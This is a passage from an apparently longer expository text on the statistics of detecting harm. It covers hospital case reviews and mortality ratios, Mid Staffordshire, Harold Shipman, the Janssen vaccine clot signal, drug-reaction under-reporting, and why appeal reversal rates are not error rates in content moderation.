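The scale hides how bad 0.45 is for a rare verdict. If both reviewers call 3.6% of deaths avoidable, they would agree on 93% of cases by luck, because nearly all the verdicts are "not avoidable". A kappa of 0.45 then means that they agree on about 96%. But in 486 records there would be only about eight deaths that both call avoidable, and some 19 that only one of them does. When one doctor calls a death avoidable, the second agrees a little less than half the time. (The interval around the kappa, 0.24 to 0.66, allows for anything from about a quarter to two thirds.)

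An overall rate can still be accurate if reviewers' mistakes roughly cancel out, but a verdict on one patient's death is unreliable. Hogan and colleagues tried to limit the number of deaths wrongly judged avoidable by having an expert discuss every death that seemed at all avoidable. They note that high reliability would take five or more reviewers per record, which they could not manage.

Reviewers' standards may also change over time. Reviewers judged 5.2% of deaths avoidable in the ten trusts studied in 2009 and 3.0% in the 24 studied in 2012/13. Care may have improved, but the later reviewers were also more aware of orders not to resuscitate, saw more recorded illness, answered a slightly different question and may have been more reluctant to criticise colleagues. Trends in case reviews are therefore as open to doubt as trends in mortality ratios.

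Reviewers seem to agree more on what went wrong. Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi (2014), in *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, read 2,010 reports of deaths that hospital staff had filed as safety incidents. Two of them sorted each report into one of 18 types and agreed with a kappa of 0.87. The comparison is loose, since they were classifying short reports with categories they had drawn up themselves. The largest group, 705 deaths, involved patients who were getting worse while staff failed to observe them, notice the decline or act in time. A hospital can work on that problem, but it can't tell from an HSMR of 110 what to fix.

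### Too few cases to rank hospitals

In 2015 the British government planned to have doctors review 2,000 hospital deaths a year and to rank hospitals by the share they found avoidable. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) objected on statistical grounds in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*. They discussed the plan and an earlier study by Hogan's group, and their article came out eleven days before the 34-trust results.

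England had about 160 acute hospitals, so each would get 12 or 13 reviews. If 5% of deaths are avoidable, as the earlier study had found, reviewers would find about 100 avoidable deaths across all the hospitals, fewer than one per hospital. At the later figure of 3.6%, they would find 72.

Abel and Lyratzopoulos then imagine an algorithm that picks out deaths so well that half of them are avoidable, though they consider such accuracy highly unrealistic. With 13 reviews per hospital, each hospital's result would be like the number of heads in 13 coin flips. Even if all 160 hospitals were equally good, seven or eight would have ten or more avoidable deaths out of 13, and the apparently worst hospitals would have 5.5 times as many as the apparently best.

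Reviewing more deaths would make the estimates more precise, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. With the 100 deaths per trust that Hogan and colleagues used, the standard error of one trust's share of deaths judged avoidable is about 1.9 percentage points, more than half of the 3.6% average. To reduce it to half a point, doctors would have to read the records of nearly 1,400 deaths per trust, more than Mid Staffordshire had in a year.

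Abel and Lyratzopoulos also object to the 50% cut-off. Imagine 100 deaths, each with a 60% chance of having been avoidable. About 60 of the patients would have lived with better care, but all 100 deaths count as avoidable because each is above the cut-off. If the chance were 20% for each death, about 20 patients would have lived, but none of the deaths would count. Abel and Lyratzopoulos recommend averaging the reviewers' probabilities instead.

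Critics of the 50% cut-off are right in principle, but it may have made little difference to the total in the 34-trust study. Reviewers put 123 deaths above the cut-off, rated another 101 as possibly avoidable but less than 50-50, and found slight evidence of avoidability in 115. Guessing a plausible probability for each grade gives a total of roughly 115 to 135 avoidable deaths, close to the 123. The 3,061 deaths in which reviewers saw no sign of avoidability are a bigger source of uncertainty. If each of those had even a 2% chance of having been avoidable, the total would rise by 61.

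Abel and Lyratzopoulos point out that mortality ratios avoid both problems because they count every death and don't require anyone to judge individual cases. A hospital regulator therefore has a precise ratio that mostly measures something else, and reviews that address the right question but cover too few patients. Abel and Lyratzopoulos still see value in the reviews for setting a national benchmark and getting hospital leaders to reflect on their own performance.

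### Reading for harm of any kind

Most patients harmed in hospital survive, so a review of deaths leaves them out. The Global Trigger Tool, developed by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the United States, is used to look for harm in any patient's record without reading every page. Nurses or pharmacists scan the record for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they check whether medical care injured the patient, and a doctor makes the final decision.

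Hospitals using the trigger tool usually draw patients' records at random and use the triggers only to search within each record, so the results give a rate of harm for all patients. The trigger-based audit of an AI system differs in that a classifier chooses which conversations are read.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the Global Trigger Tool with two cheaper methods: automated indicators that search discharge codes for signs of harm, and voluntary reporting by staff. They tested all three methods on the same 795 patients at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. At one hospital, a team led by doctors also read everything available on each patient, which made it possible to estimate each method's sensitivity.

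| Method | Adverse events found | Of these, deaths | Sensitivity at one hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger review | 354 | 4 | 94.9% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 4 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 | 0% |

A third of the admissions involved at least one adverse event. Staff had reported 4 of the 393 events and none of the eight deaths. They were no more likely to report severe harm than mild harm, so staff reports can't be relied on to reveal the worst cases.

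The deaths are also a reason not to rely on the trigger tool alone. The table lists each event under only one method, and it lists four of the eight deaths under the automated indicators, which found less than a tenth of all events. Eight deaths are too few to generalise from, but a crude check of codes seems to have been worth doing alongside reading the records.

Everyone who wrote the study had ties to the institute that developed the tool and paid for part of the research. The study counted any injury from care, preventable or not, that needed extra monitoring or treatment, and more than half of the events were temporary harms in the mildest category. "Ten times" therefore refers to a broad class of harm. On the other hand, even the full reading could find only what someone had written down.

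Later work by others supports the low figure for voluntary reports. In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014), a team in Linköping, Sweden, reviewed 20 randomly selected records every month for four years. They found 271 adverse events in 960 records, affecting about one patient in five. Staff had reported 17 of these events, or 6.3%.

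The hospital's reporting system received 24,834 reports over those four years. At the rate found in the sample, the hospital's 128,100 comparable admissions would have involved about 36,000 adverse events. A manager who compared the two totals might have thought that staff were reporting two thirds of the harm. But many of the reports must have been about other things, since the system also collects near misses and incidents without injury. Nobody could have learned this from the number of reports, but a review of 960 records was enough to show it.

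Twenty records a month were enough to detect harm because it was so common, but too few to track changes in it. Rutberg and colleagues saw no significant fall in harm over the four years despite several safety campaigns. With 240 records a year, however, the share of harmed patients would have had to change by about seven percentage points between two years to be distinguishable from chance.

American hospitals have since improved at noticing harm. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had captured the harms that its own review found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The systems missed 49% of them in October 2018, down from 86% in a 2012 report, according to the trade publication TechTarget. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that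 staff often did not regard the missed events as harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events to outside authorities, and that hospitals reported five.

Reviewers agree better on whether harm happened than on whether a death was avoidable. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review of earlier studies in which the average kappa for the tool was 0.65. Reviewers disagree more about whether harm was preventable. The Linköping reviewers judged 71% of adverse events preventable. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) used a similar trigger method on a random sample of admissions to 11 Massachusetts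 hospitals. According to NEJM Journal Watch, nearly 24% of about 2,800 admissions involved an adverse event, close to the Swedish figure, but reviewers judged only 23% of the events preventable. Rutberg and colleagues suggest that their figure is high because they counted almost every hospital infection as preventable. A threefold difference could easily come from the reviewers' standards, so comparing two hospitals on preventable harm makes little sense unless the same people read both sets of records.

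### Mid Staffordshire

In April 2007 a published guide to English hospitals gave Mid Staffordshire an HSMR of 127. Its managers had expected 114. They set up a group to look into mortality, which spent much of its effort trying to show that poor coding had produced the high figure.

The coding was poor. Staff went back to the notes for nine of the 14 deaths recorded under fainting and changed the diagnosis in six, but they checked only the codes and did not review the patients' care. A report to the trust's board also compared the plain death rate, 1.3% to 1.5% of admissions, with a national range of 1.5% to 3%, and cited this as assurance that there was no obvious major problem. Unlike the HSMR, the plain rate is not adjusted for how ill the patients are.

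Donaldson and colleagues describe this as a general habit. Hospitals with normal mortality figures are unlikely to investigate further, and those with high figures start by trying to show that the data are wrong.

The regional health authority commissioned university researchers to examine the ratio, and in June 2008 they reported that the method was not fit for purpose. As part of the same work, reviewers read the notes of 231 patients who had died at another hospital in the region, where the ratio was 143. These patients had seemed to be at low risk of death. In 69 cases the reviewers found problems that might have contributed to the death, and in seven others they found problems that had caused the death of a patient who might have been expected to survive. Many of the 69 cases involved infections caught in the hospital. The review showed how much a hospital with a high ratio could learn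 from reading its records.

By then the national regulator, the Healthcare Commission, had begun its own inquiry. Its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) describes 11 separate alerts about high mortality at the trust, an unprecedented number. Mortality was not high among patients who came in for planned treatment, but the standardised mortality ratio for adults admitted as emergencies was between 127 and 145 in each of three years. The figures narrowed the problem to emergency admissions but did not show what was going wrong.

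When the Commission announced its investigation, 103 patients and relatives contacted it, and 99 of them were critical. The Commission acknowledged that they were not a representative sample, but their accounts matched what its staff found in interviews, on visits and in the notes of 30 patients who had died. Receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients arriving at the emergency department. Nurses had not been trained to read the heart monitors, which were sometimes switched off. The hospital had one operating list for emergencies at weekends, so a patient who broke a hip on Friday might wait until Monday or Tuesday and go without food for many hours each day.

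The managers' doubts about the HSMR were reasonable, and the 34-trust study later supported many of them. Their mistake was to treat the measure's weakness as evidence of good care. As a trigger, the ratio only had to be good enough to justify reading 30 sets of notes. Most alerts lead to no further action. By August 2010 regulators had closed 87 mortality alerts from across England and escalated eight of them, but all eight concerned Mid Staffordshire.

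Nobody knows how many people died at Mid Staffs because of poor care. A widely repeated figure of 400 to 1,200 deaths came from the gap between observed and expected deaths, but Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* argues that it tells us very little about what happened. The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) fell to 92 in 2008/09, but the trust had also changed how it coded patients receiving end-of-life care, so the fall cannot be attributed to better treatment alone.

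### Harold Shipman

Case review can also miss harm that counting deaths would have revealed. Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester who killed patients, most of them elderly, with injections of diamorphine. A court convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000, and a public inquiry later concluded that he had killed 215 people between 1975 and 1998.

Each of Shipman's murders looked like a plausible natural death on its own. He signed the death certificates himself, naming causes such as heart disease, stroke or old age, and altered medical records to fit, so anyone who read one of these files was reading his account of the death. Cremations required a second doctor's signature, which colleagues provided.

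The number of deaths was harder to disguise. In March 1998 a doctor at a neighbouring practice told the coroner that Shipman's patients were dying at a strikingly high rate. The police investigated but found too little to act on, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September. Statisticians including David Spiegelhalter later reanalysed the data and found that routine monitoring of death counts could have raised an alarm years earlier.

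Such monitoring works by adding up excess deaths over time. Suppose 30 of a doctor's patients would normally die each year, and the doctor murders another nine, which is about Shipman's average. In a single year, about one innocent doctor in 15 would have 39 or more deaths by chance. Over five years, the murderer would have 195 deaths instead of the expected 150, and only about one innocent doctor in 4,000 would have that many or more. Over ten years, fewer than one in two million would reach the murderer's total.

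The 50 people in the invented example were too few to show up in the figures for a million users. Shipman's victims were all on one doctor's list, so nine a year are a large share of the total in a count of deaths by doctor. That count still isn't enough to identify a murderer, because a health authority that checked 8,000 doctors after five years would find about two innocent ones with figures as bad as his. It would find more whose patients were older or frailer than the model assumed, for instance because the doctor looked after a nursing home. To distinguish a murderer from these doctors, the authority would need evidence that the doctor had not written, such as a post-mortem examination or the account of a relative who was there.

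## Six blood-clot reports and the pause of a COVID-19 vaccine

Vaccine regulators use both kinds of monitoring on the same population, so the two can be compared directly. In March 2021 the United States began using a one-dose COVID-19 vaccine from Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company. A survey of volunteers measured the rates of side effects, while VAERS, the national database of adverse event reports, collected individual cases. Six weeks later the authorities paused use of the vaccine because of six reports of blood clots.

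*Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) presents the results of both systems. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran the survey, v-safe, which texted participants links to short questionnaires about their symptoms and whether they had missed work or needed medical care. In the week after their injection, 338,765 Janssen recipients completed at least one questionnaire. Of these, 59% reported fatigue, 52% headache and 35% fever. On the day after the injection, 28% of those who answered could not carry on their normal activities. Only 1.4% sought medical care during the week.

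VAERS relies on reports that doctors, manufacturers and members of the public send in, rather than on a sample. During the pandemic, vaccine providers had to report certain events, including all deaths. By 21 April, VAERS had processed 13,725 reports about the Janssen vaccine, 97% of them non-serious. The most common symptoms were headache, fever and chills, and the blood-clot cases of concern made up roughly one report in 800, so a summary of VAERS would have looked about as reassuring as the survey.

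### The odds of finding a case in the survey

Those cases were of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), which is a blood clot combined with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. By late April doctors had confirmed 17, of which 14 involved a clot in the veins that drain the brain. Americans had received 7.98 million doses, so the rate was about 2.1 per million. The expected number of cases among the survey's respondents was

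$$338{,}765 \times \frac{17}{7{,}980{,}000} \approx 0.72,$$

and the chance that there were none at all was $e^{-0.72}$, or 49%. With no cases, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the risk at 8.9 per million, four times the rate that the confirmed cases gave. CDC would have needed about 1.4 million respondents for a 95% chance of including even one case.

The result of this calculation depends on which case count is used. When the authorities paused the vaccine, they knew of only six cases in 6.8 million doses. At that rate, the survey would have had a 74% chance of containing no cases. But doctors had not yet recognised all the cases. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports 39 cases among people vaccinated before the pause. That makes the rate about 4.9 per million, at which the survey would have contained 1.7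 cases on average, with a 19% chance of none.

One or two cases would still not have changed any percentage that v-safe produced. Their timing also made them harder to find. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 early patients whose symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination, with a median of 8. At least half therefore fell ill after the week the published survey results covered. A patient whose headache began on day 7 would have been one of about 15,000 respondents who reported a headache that day. Twelve of the 15 patients went into intensive care, where people are unlikely to answer a health questionnaire by text message.

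The survey could lead to reviews of individual cases, but those reviews took place in the reporting system, VAERS. CDC staff phoned respondents who had sought medical care and encouraged them to file a VAERS report where appropriate. The published percentages imply about 4,700 such respondents, few enough for staff to call.

### Why six reports were enough

*Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) announced on 13 April that the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, were reviewing the six cases. Six cases in 6.8 million doses is less than one per million, and a population that size has many strokes, heart attacks and ordinary clots unrelated to vaccination in six weeks.

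These cases were different because the patients had clots in an unusual place and low platelets at the same time. Low platelets would normally make a doctor worry about bleeding. The combination resembles a rare reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but none of the 15 patients MacNeil and colleagues describe had any known previous exposure to the drug.

The combination is also extremely rare in unvaccinated people. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* (Hovi, Palmu and colleagues, 2023) later measured its rate using national registers that cover all 5.5 million people in Finland. Before vaccination, there were 0.18 cases of a brain clot with low platelets per million people in 28 days. At that rate, 6.8 million people would have about 1.2 cases in the four weeks after an injection. Six or more would occur by chance less than one time in 500.

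The patients' ages made coincidence still less likely. Of the 15 early cases, 13 were in women aged 18 to 49, who had received about 1.9 million doses. The Finnish registers contained no case among unvaccinated women aged 16 to 54, over what works out as roughly 21 million 28-day periods. By the rule of three, the background rate in such women is at most 0.14 per million per period, which would give at most 0.3 cases among the American women. (Choosing the group after seeing the cases exaggerates the contrast, but not by enough to explain 13 cases against 0.3.)

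American doctors also had reports from several European countries of the same syndrome after the AstraZeneca vaccine. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency said that doctors and recipients should be alerted to it. The AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines both use a modified adenovirus to carry their instructions into cells. *US Case Reports of Cerebral Venous Sinus Thrombosis With Thrombocytopenia* (See, Su and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposed mechanism for the European cases, similar to the heparin reaction. One man in Janssen's trial had also had a brain clot with low platelets, and the European reports made his case look less like bad luck.

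Finally, physicians at CDC and the FDA checked the reports against medical records and discussed them with blood specialists. The other reports in VAERS show why such checks matter. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, reviewers had confirmed only four and were still examining four more. Of the 88 people whose deaths were reported, three had had the brain clot, and no other death appeared to be connected with the vaccine. The evidence for that last finding was limited, because in 34 of the 88 reports the reviewers knew only that the person had been found dead, and they had death certificates for just 12.

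Reading the records also led CDC to warn doctors not to give these patients heparin, a common treatment for clots. CDC could not have drawn that advice from a rate. The warning did not visibly reduce deaths. Oliver and colleagues count five deaths among the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause and three among the 15 vaccinated afterwards. These numbers are small, and severe brain clots may have progressed too fast for better-informed treatment to help.

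The six reports could justify a pause, but to decide whether to resume, CDC's vaccine advisory committee also needed the number of doses given and a model of the epidemic. MacNeil and colleagues report an estimate that six more months of use in all adults would cause 26 cases of the syndrome and prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths. The balance was much closer for younger women. A million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven cases and, over a month, prevent six deaths and 56 admissions to intensive care.

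On 23 April the committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning added. Those who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. Limiting the vaccine to people over 50 would have prevented nearly all the expected cases, but made vaccination harder for homeless people and others who might not return for a second dose of another vaccine. The pause also lowered the share of American adults willing to take the Janssen vaccine, from 49% before it to 19% six days after it began.

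### Screening a database by number

In the Janssen case, doctors knew what to look for. When they don't, drug-safety agencies can screen their databases by checking whether a particular event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The calculation starts from a two-by-two table, shown here with invented numbers.

| | Reports of the clot | Reports of anything else | All reports |
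| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine A | 6 | 9,994 | 10,000 |
| All other vaccines | 5 | 99,995 | 100,000 |

With $a$ and $b$ for the two cells in the first row and $c$ and $d$ for those in the second, the proportional reporting ratio is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{6/10{,}000}{5/100{,}000} = 12.$$

The clot's share of reports is 12 times as high for vaccine A as for other vaccines. A common rule of thumb requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic, which measures departure from chance, of at least 4. Vaccine A easily meets these criteria, so the result is a signal, a pattern of reports that warrants investigation but does not yet prove a cause.

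The ratio is not a rate, because its calculation leaves out the number of people vaccinated. Vaccine A's ratio is 12 whether a million or a hundred million people received it. The ratio also changes with people's reporting habits, even when the danger to patients stays the same. If a news story prompts 10,000 extra reports of sore arms after vaccine A, the clot's share of the vaccine's reports halves and the ratio falls to 6. If a news story about clots instead prompts doctors to send in six older cases they had not thought worth reporting, the ratio rises to about 24.

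A bad comparison group can hide a real risk. Suppose another vaccine in the table causes the same clot, so that 55 of the 100,000 comparison reports mention it instead of 5. The ratio drops to about 1.1, and the clot no longer stands out in vaccine A's reports. The Janssen vaccine could have a similar problem in a worldwide database, where the comparison group would include AstraZeneca's vaccine.

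The screen also needs a defined event to count. VAERS staff code each symptom with a standard medical dictionary, but TTS was a newly defined condition. Counting all clots would have mixed TTS cases with many ordinary ones. Someone had to notice that the clots and low platelet counts belonged together before a computer could count them as one condition.

False signals are common as well. In *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines*, Park, Park and colleagues (2022) screened the World Health Organization's database and found a significant signal for clots in the brain's veins after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use messenger RNA instead of an adenovirus. The signal rested on 756 cases among 1,154,023 reports, or 0.07%, which does not measure the share of vaccinated people who had a clot.

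Medical records, however, gave no reason to think that the signal reflected a large risk. CDC (2021), in a briefing for clinicians, described a search of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccine safety through patients' health records. The search found ten apparent brain clots after 5.2 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Reviewers ruled out five, and none of the other five patients had low platelets. At the Finnish background rate for brain clots of any kind, 1.3 per million in 28 days, about seven would be expected from that many doses. The comparison is rough because some recipients had been followed for only a few days.

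### Reactions that nobody reports

A low number of reports may mean that a reaction is rare or that few people report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

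These figures are a poor basis for correcting the count of clot cases, because under-reporting varies enormously with the kind of harm. If VAERS had missed 94% of the clot cases, the 17 confirmed ones would imply a total of about 280, or 35 per million doses. If it had missed 85%, the total would be about 110, or 14 per million. Headaches, for example, were rarely reported. If the v-safe figure of 52% held for everyone who received the Janssen vaccine, about 4.2 million people had a headache within a week. VAERS had some 4,700 reports that mentioned one, or about one for every 900 people with a headache. People expect a headache after a vaccination and see no reason to tell the government.

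Doctors are more likely to report a brain clot in a healthy woman of 35 than a familiar side effect. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites research on what physicians say they would report. They said they would be most likely to report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug (81%). The main reasons for not reporting were that the reaction was already well known, that it was trivial, or that the doctor was unsure whether the drug had caused it. These habits make a reporting system poor at measuring familiar harms but fairly good at discovering new ones, as VAERS did in April 2021.

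Relying on that would be unwise. Aung and colleagues also cite a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and only 4% reached the national reporting programme. A review of 50 earlier studies most often linked under-reporting to ignorance of what to report, followed by lethargy and diffidence, meaning reluctance to report a mere suspicion. Fear of litigation or investigation came up less often, in about a quarter of the studies. An operator that wants more complaints about an AI system can address ignorance and lethargy by making the complaint form short and easy to find.

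The total number of reports can rise without any improvement in the reporting of serious reactions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) covers 407,882 reports about drugs other than vaccines. Between 2017 and 2018, the number of reports per 10,000 patients with prescriptions rose from 5.6 to 12.3. The most likely cause is a European rule, fully in force from November 2017, that requires drug companies to pass on non-serious reports as well. Nearly all the growth came from consumers reporting non-serious reactions, while serious reports stayed at around 3 per 10,000 patients. Dubrall and colleagues think that most older estimates of under-reporting are now out of date. They are probably right about the total, but the steady rate of serious reports gives little reason to believe that doctors and patients have become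 better at reporting serious reactions.

Raw counts can also run too high. A doctor, a relative and the manufacturer may each report the same patient, so reviewers have to remove duplicates before counting. Publicity brings in both real cases that doctors had overlooked and unrelated illnesses that happened to follow an injection. Reports alone also can't give a rate, because they don't show how many people received the vaccine. CDC could calculate a rate for the Janssen vaccine only because health departments separately counted the doses. Reports about AI medical devices have the same limitation.

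### Measuring the risk

Cohort studies avoid these problems by starting from everyone who received a vaccine, whether or not anyone filed a report. In a Finnish cohort study by Hovi and colleagues, two of the 200,397 people who received the AstraZeneca vaccine had a brain clot with low platelets within 28 days. That is 67 times the background rate, or 40 times after adjustment for age and sex (95% interval 6 to 161). The estimate is imprecise because it is based on two cases, but even the bottom of the interval is six times the background rate.

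The aggregate figure depended on a review of each case. The hospital registers listed 167 episodes of brain clots between January 2020 and April 2021. Physicians reviewed the scan reports and patient notes, with two reviewers for each case, and confirmed 117. They found low platelets in 18 of those. An analysis based on the diagnosis codes alone would have included 50 episodes that were not new, confirmed clots.

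The cohort evidence is less conclusive for the Janssen vaccine. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* (Li, Burn and colleagues, 2022) matched 762,517 Janssen recipients in Germany, Spain and the United States with 2.9 million similar Pfizer recipients. Clots in the legs or lungs combined with low platelets were 2.26 times as common after Janssen's vaccine as after Pfizer's, but the 95% interval ran from 0.93 to 5.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference in this risk. The pooled estimate did not cover brain clots, the most common form among the early reports.

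The same study illustrates dilution. When Li and colleagues counted all clots in the legs and lungs in American insurance claims, with or without low platelets, the ratio was 1.06, and they found no evidence of added risk. There were 190 such clots among about 624,000 Janssen recipients. At the rate in VAERS, two or three of those recipients would have had the new syndrome. Safety reviewers who tracked only the overall rate of clots would have passed the vaccine.

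Regulators ended up using a figure that combined the two approaches. Physicians confirmed each reported case from medical records, and CDC divided the total by the number of doses. Oliver and colleagues reported 54 cases and eight deaths in 14.1 million doses through the end of August 2021, or 3.8 cases per million. This leaves out any unreported cases, so the true rate is probably higher. Oliver and colleagues judged that the vaccine caused the syndrome because of the syndrome's distinctive features, its timing after vaccination and a plausible mechanism.

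The longer count also showed that the risk extended beyond younger women. Women aged 18 to 49 made up 13 of the first 15 cases but only 26 of the 54 counted by August. The first 15 patients were all women, but 17 of the 54 were men. In December 2021, when other vaccines were plentiful, the advisory committee voted 15 to 0 to recommend the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Janssen's for all adults.

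## What appeals against content moderation show about wrongful removals

Unlike drug regulators, who have to persuade doctors to report harm, social media companies receive millions of complaints from people whose posts or accounts they have removed, and they rule on most of them. In the first half of 2025, users in the European Union filed 3.8 million complaints about closed Facebook accounts alone, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months, 97% of them automatically, and restored about 860,000 after complaints. Despite the large number of individual rulings, the published figures don't show how often automated moderation makes a mistake about a person.

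### What platforms publish

Platforms mostly report three figures: prevalence, the proactive rate and the number of removals. Prevalence is the share of views that land on rule-breaking content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at about 0.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Pinterest also estimates prevalence. Meta defines the proactive rate as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it.

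None of these figures measures harm to someone whose post or account the platform wrongly removes. Suppose a faulty classifier deletes 10,000 innocent family photos before anyone reports them. Nobody can view a deleted photo, so none of them appears in the prevalence sample. The volume of removals rises by 10,000, and the proactive rate probably rises slightly, because each photo counts as a violation the platform found by itself until someone corrects the mistake. An operator watching these figures would think moderation had improved a little.

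EU law also requires large platforms to publish indicators of accuracy. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall (sensitivity) of 52%. Accuracy can be this high when recall is low because nearly everything people post is harmless. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, Facebook would remove 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 harmless posts, yet still decide correctly on 99.95% of all posts. For users' content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%.

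The EU also runs a public database to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. The eight largest social media platforms sent 630 million records in that half-year. These records are poorly suited to case-level review because they contain only metadata, and nobody can trace one to a particular post or user. They also don't match the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the database.

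### The right to appeal in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives users several ways to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post or restricts an account to send the user a statement of reasons that also explains how to contest the decision. Article 20 lets the user file an internal complaint, after which the platform reviews its own decision. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body.

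*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, lists nine such bodies in eight countries. They are free or nearly free for users because the platforms pay. Their decisions are not binding, although platforms must engage with them in good faith. Users can also go to court, but few would do that over a deleted post.

Platforms reverse many of the moderation decisions that users appeal. Users appealed 165 million decisions through internal complaints in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the figures in platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome.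 The rate was 10% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and 94% at the online retailer SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

Maynard may well be right that the reversal rate is the closest thing the DSA offers to "a self-graded error rate", but it is not a very close approximation of one.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts. Users appeal 30,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 9,000. The reversals are 30% of appeals and 0.9% of removals. Neither percentage is the error rate, because nobody has reviewed the other 970,000 posts again. The table shows the total number of wrong removals under different assumptions about those posts, assuming every appeal was decided correctly.

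| Share of unappealed removals that were wrong | Wrong removals in total | Share of all removals | Share of wrong removals that appeals corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 13,850 | 1.4% | 65% |
| 5% | 57,500 | 5.8% | 16% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% | 3% |

The appeal figures are the same in every row, so the platform has to review a random sample of the unappealed removals to find out which row is closest to the truth. Reviewing 1,000 of them would take one person about 17 hours at a minute per post. If 50 were mistakes, the estimated error rate for unappealed removals would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. The total would then be between 44,000 and 71,000 wrong removals.

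The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Let $e$ be the share of removals that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal, and $a_r$ the same share for rightly removed posts. If the platform rules correctly on every appeal,

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}.$$

In the middle row of the table, the owners of 16% of wrongly removed posts appeal, compared with 2.2% for rightly removed posts. If the platform adds an easier appeal button and twice as many people whose posts did break the rules appeal, the reversal rate drops from 30% to 18%, even though the platform makes as many mistakes as before.

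Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025 provide a real example. The ratios are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern removals from before that period.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints | Restored per 100 removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94 | 2.5 |
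| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 15 | 46 | 6.8 |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 9.5 | 35 | 3.3 |

Facebook restored the same share of removals for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct, but the reversal rate on appeal was eight times as high for cybersecurity because a much smaller share of those removals were appealed. People who post malicious links for a living probably don't appeal when they lose one, while people who lose a post over hateful conduct often think they were right to write it. The table doesn't show whether the true error rates are equal or far apart.

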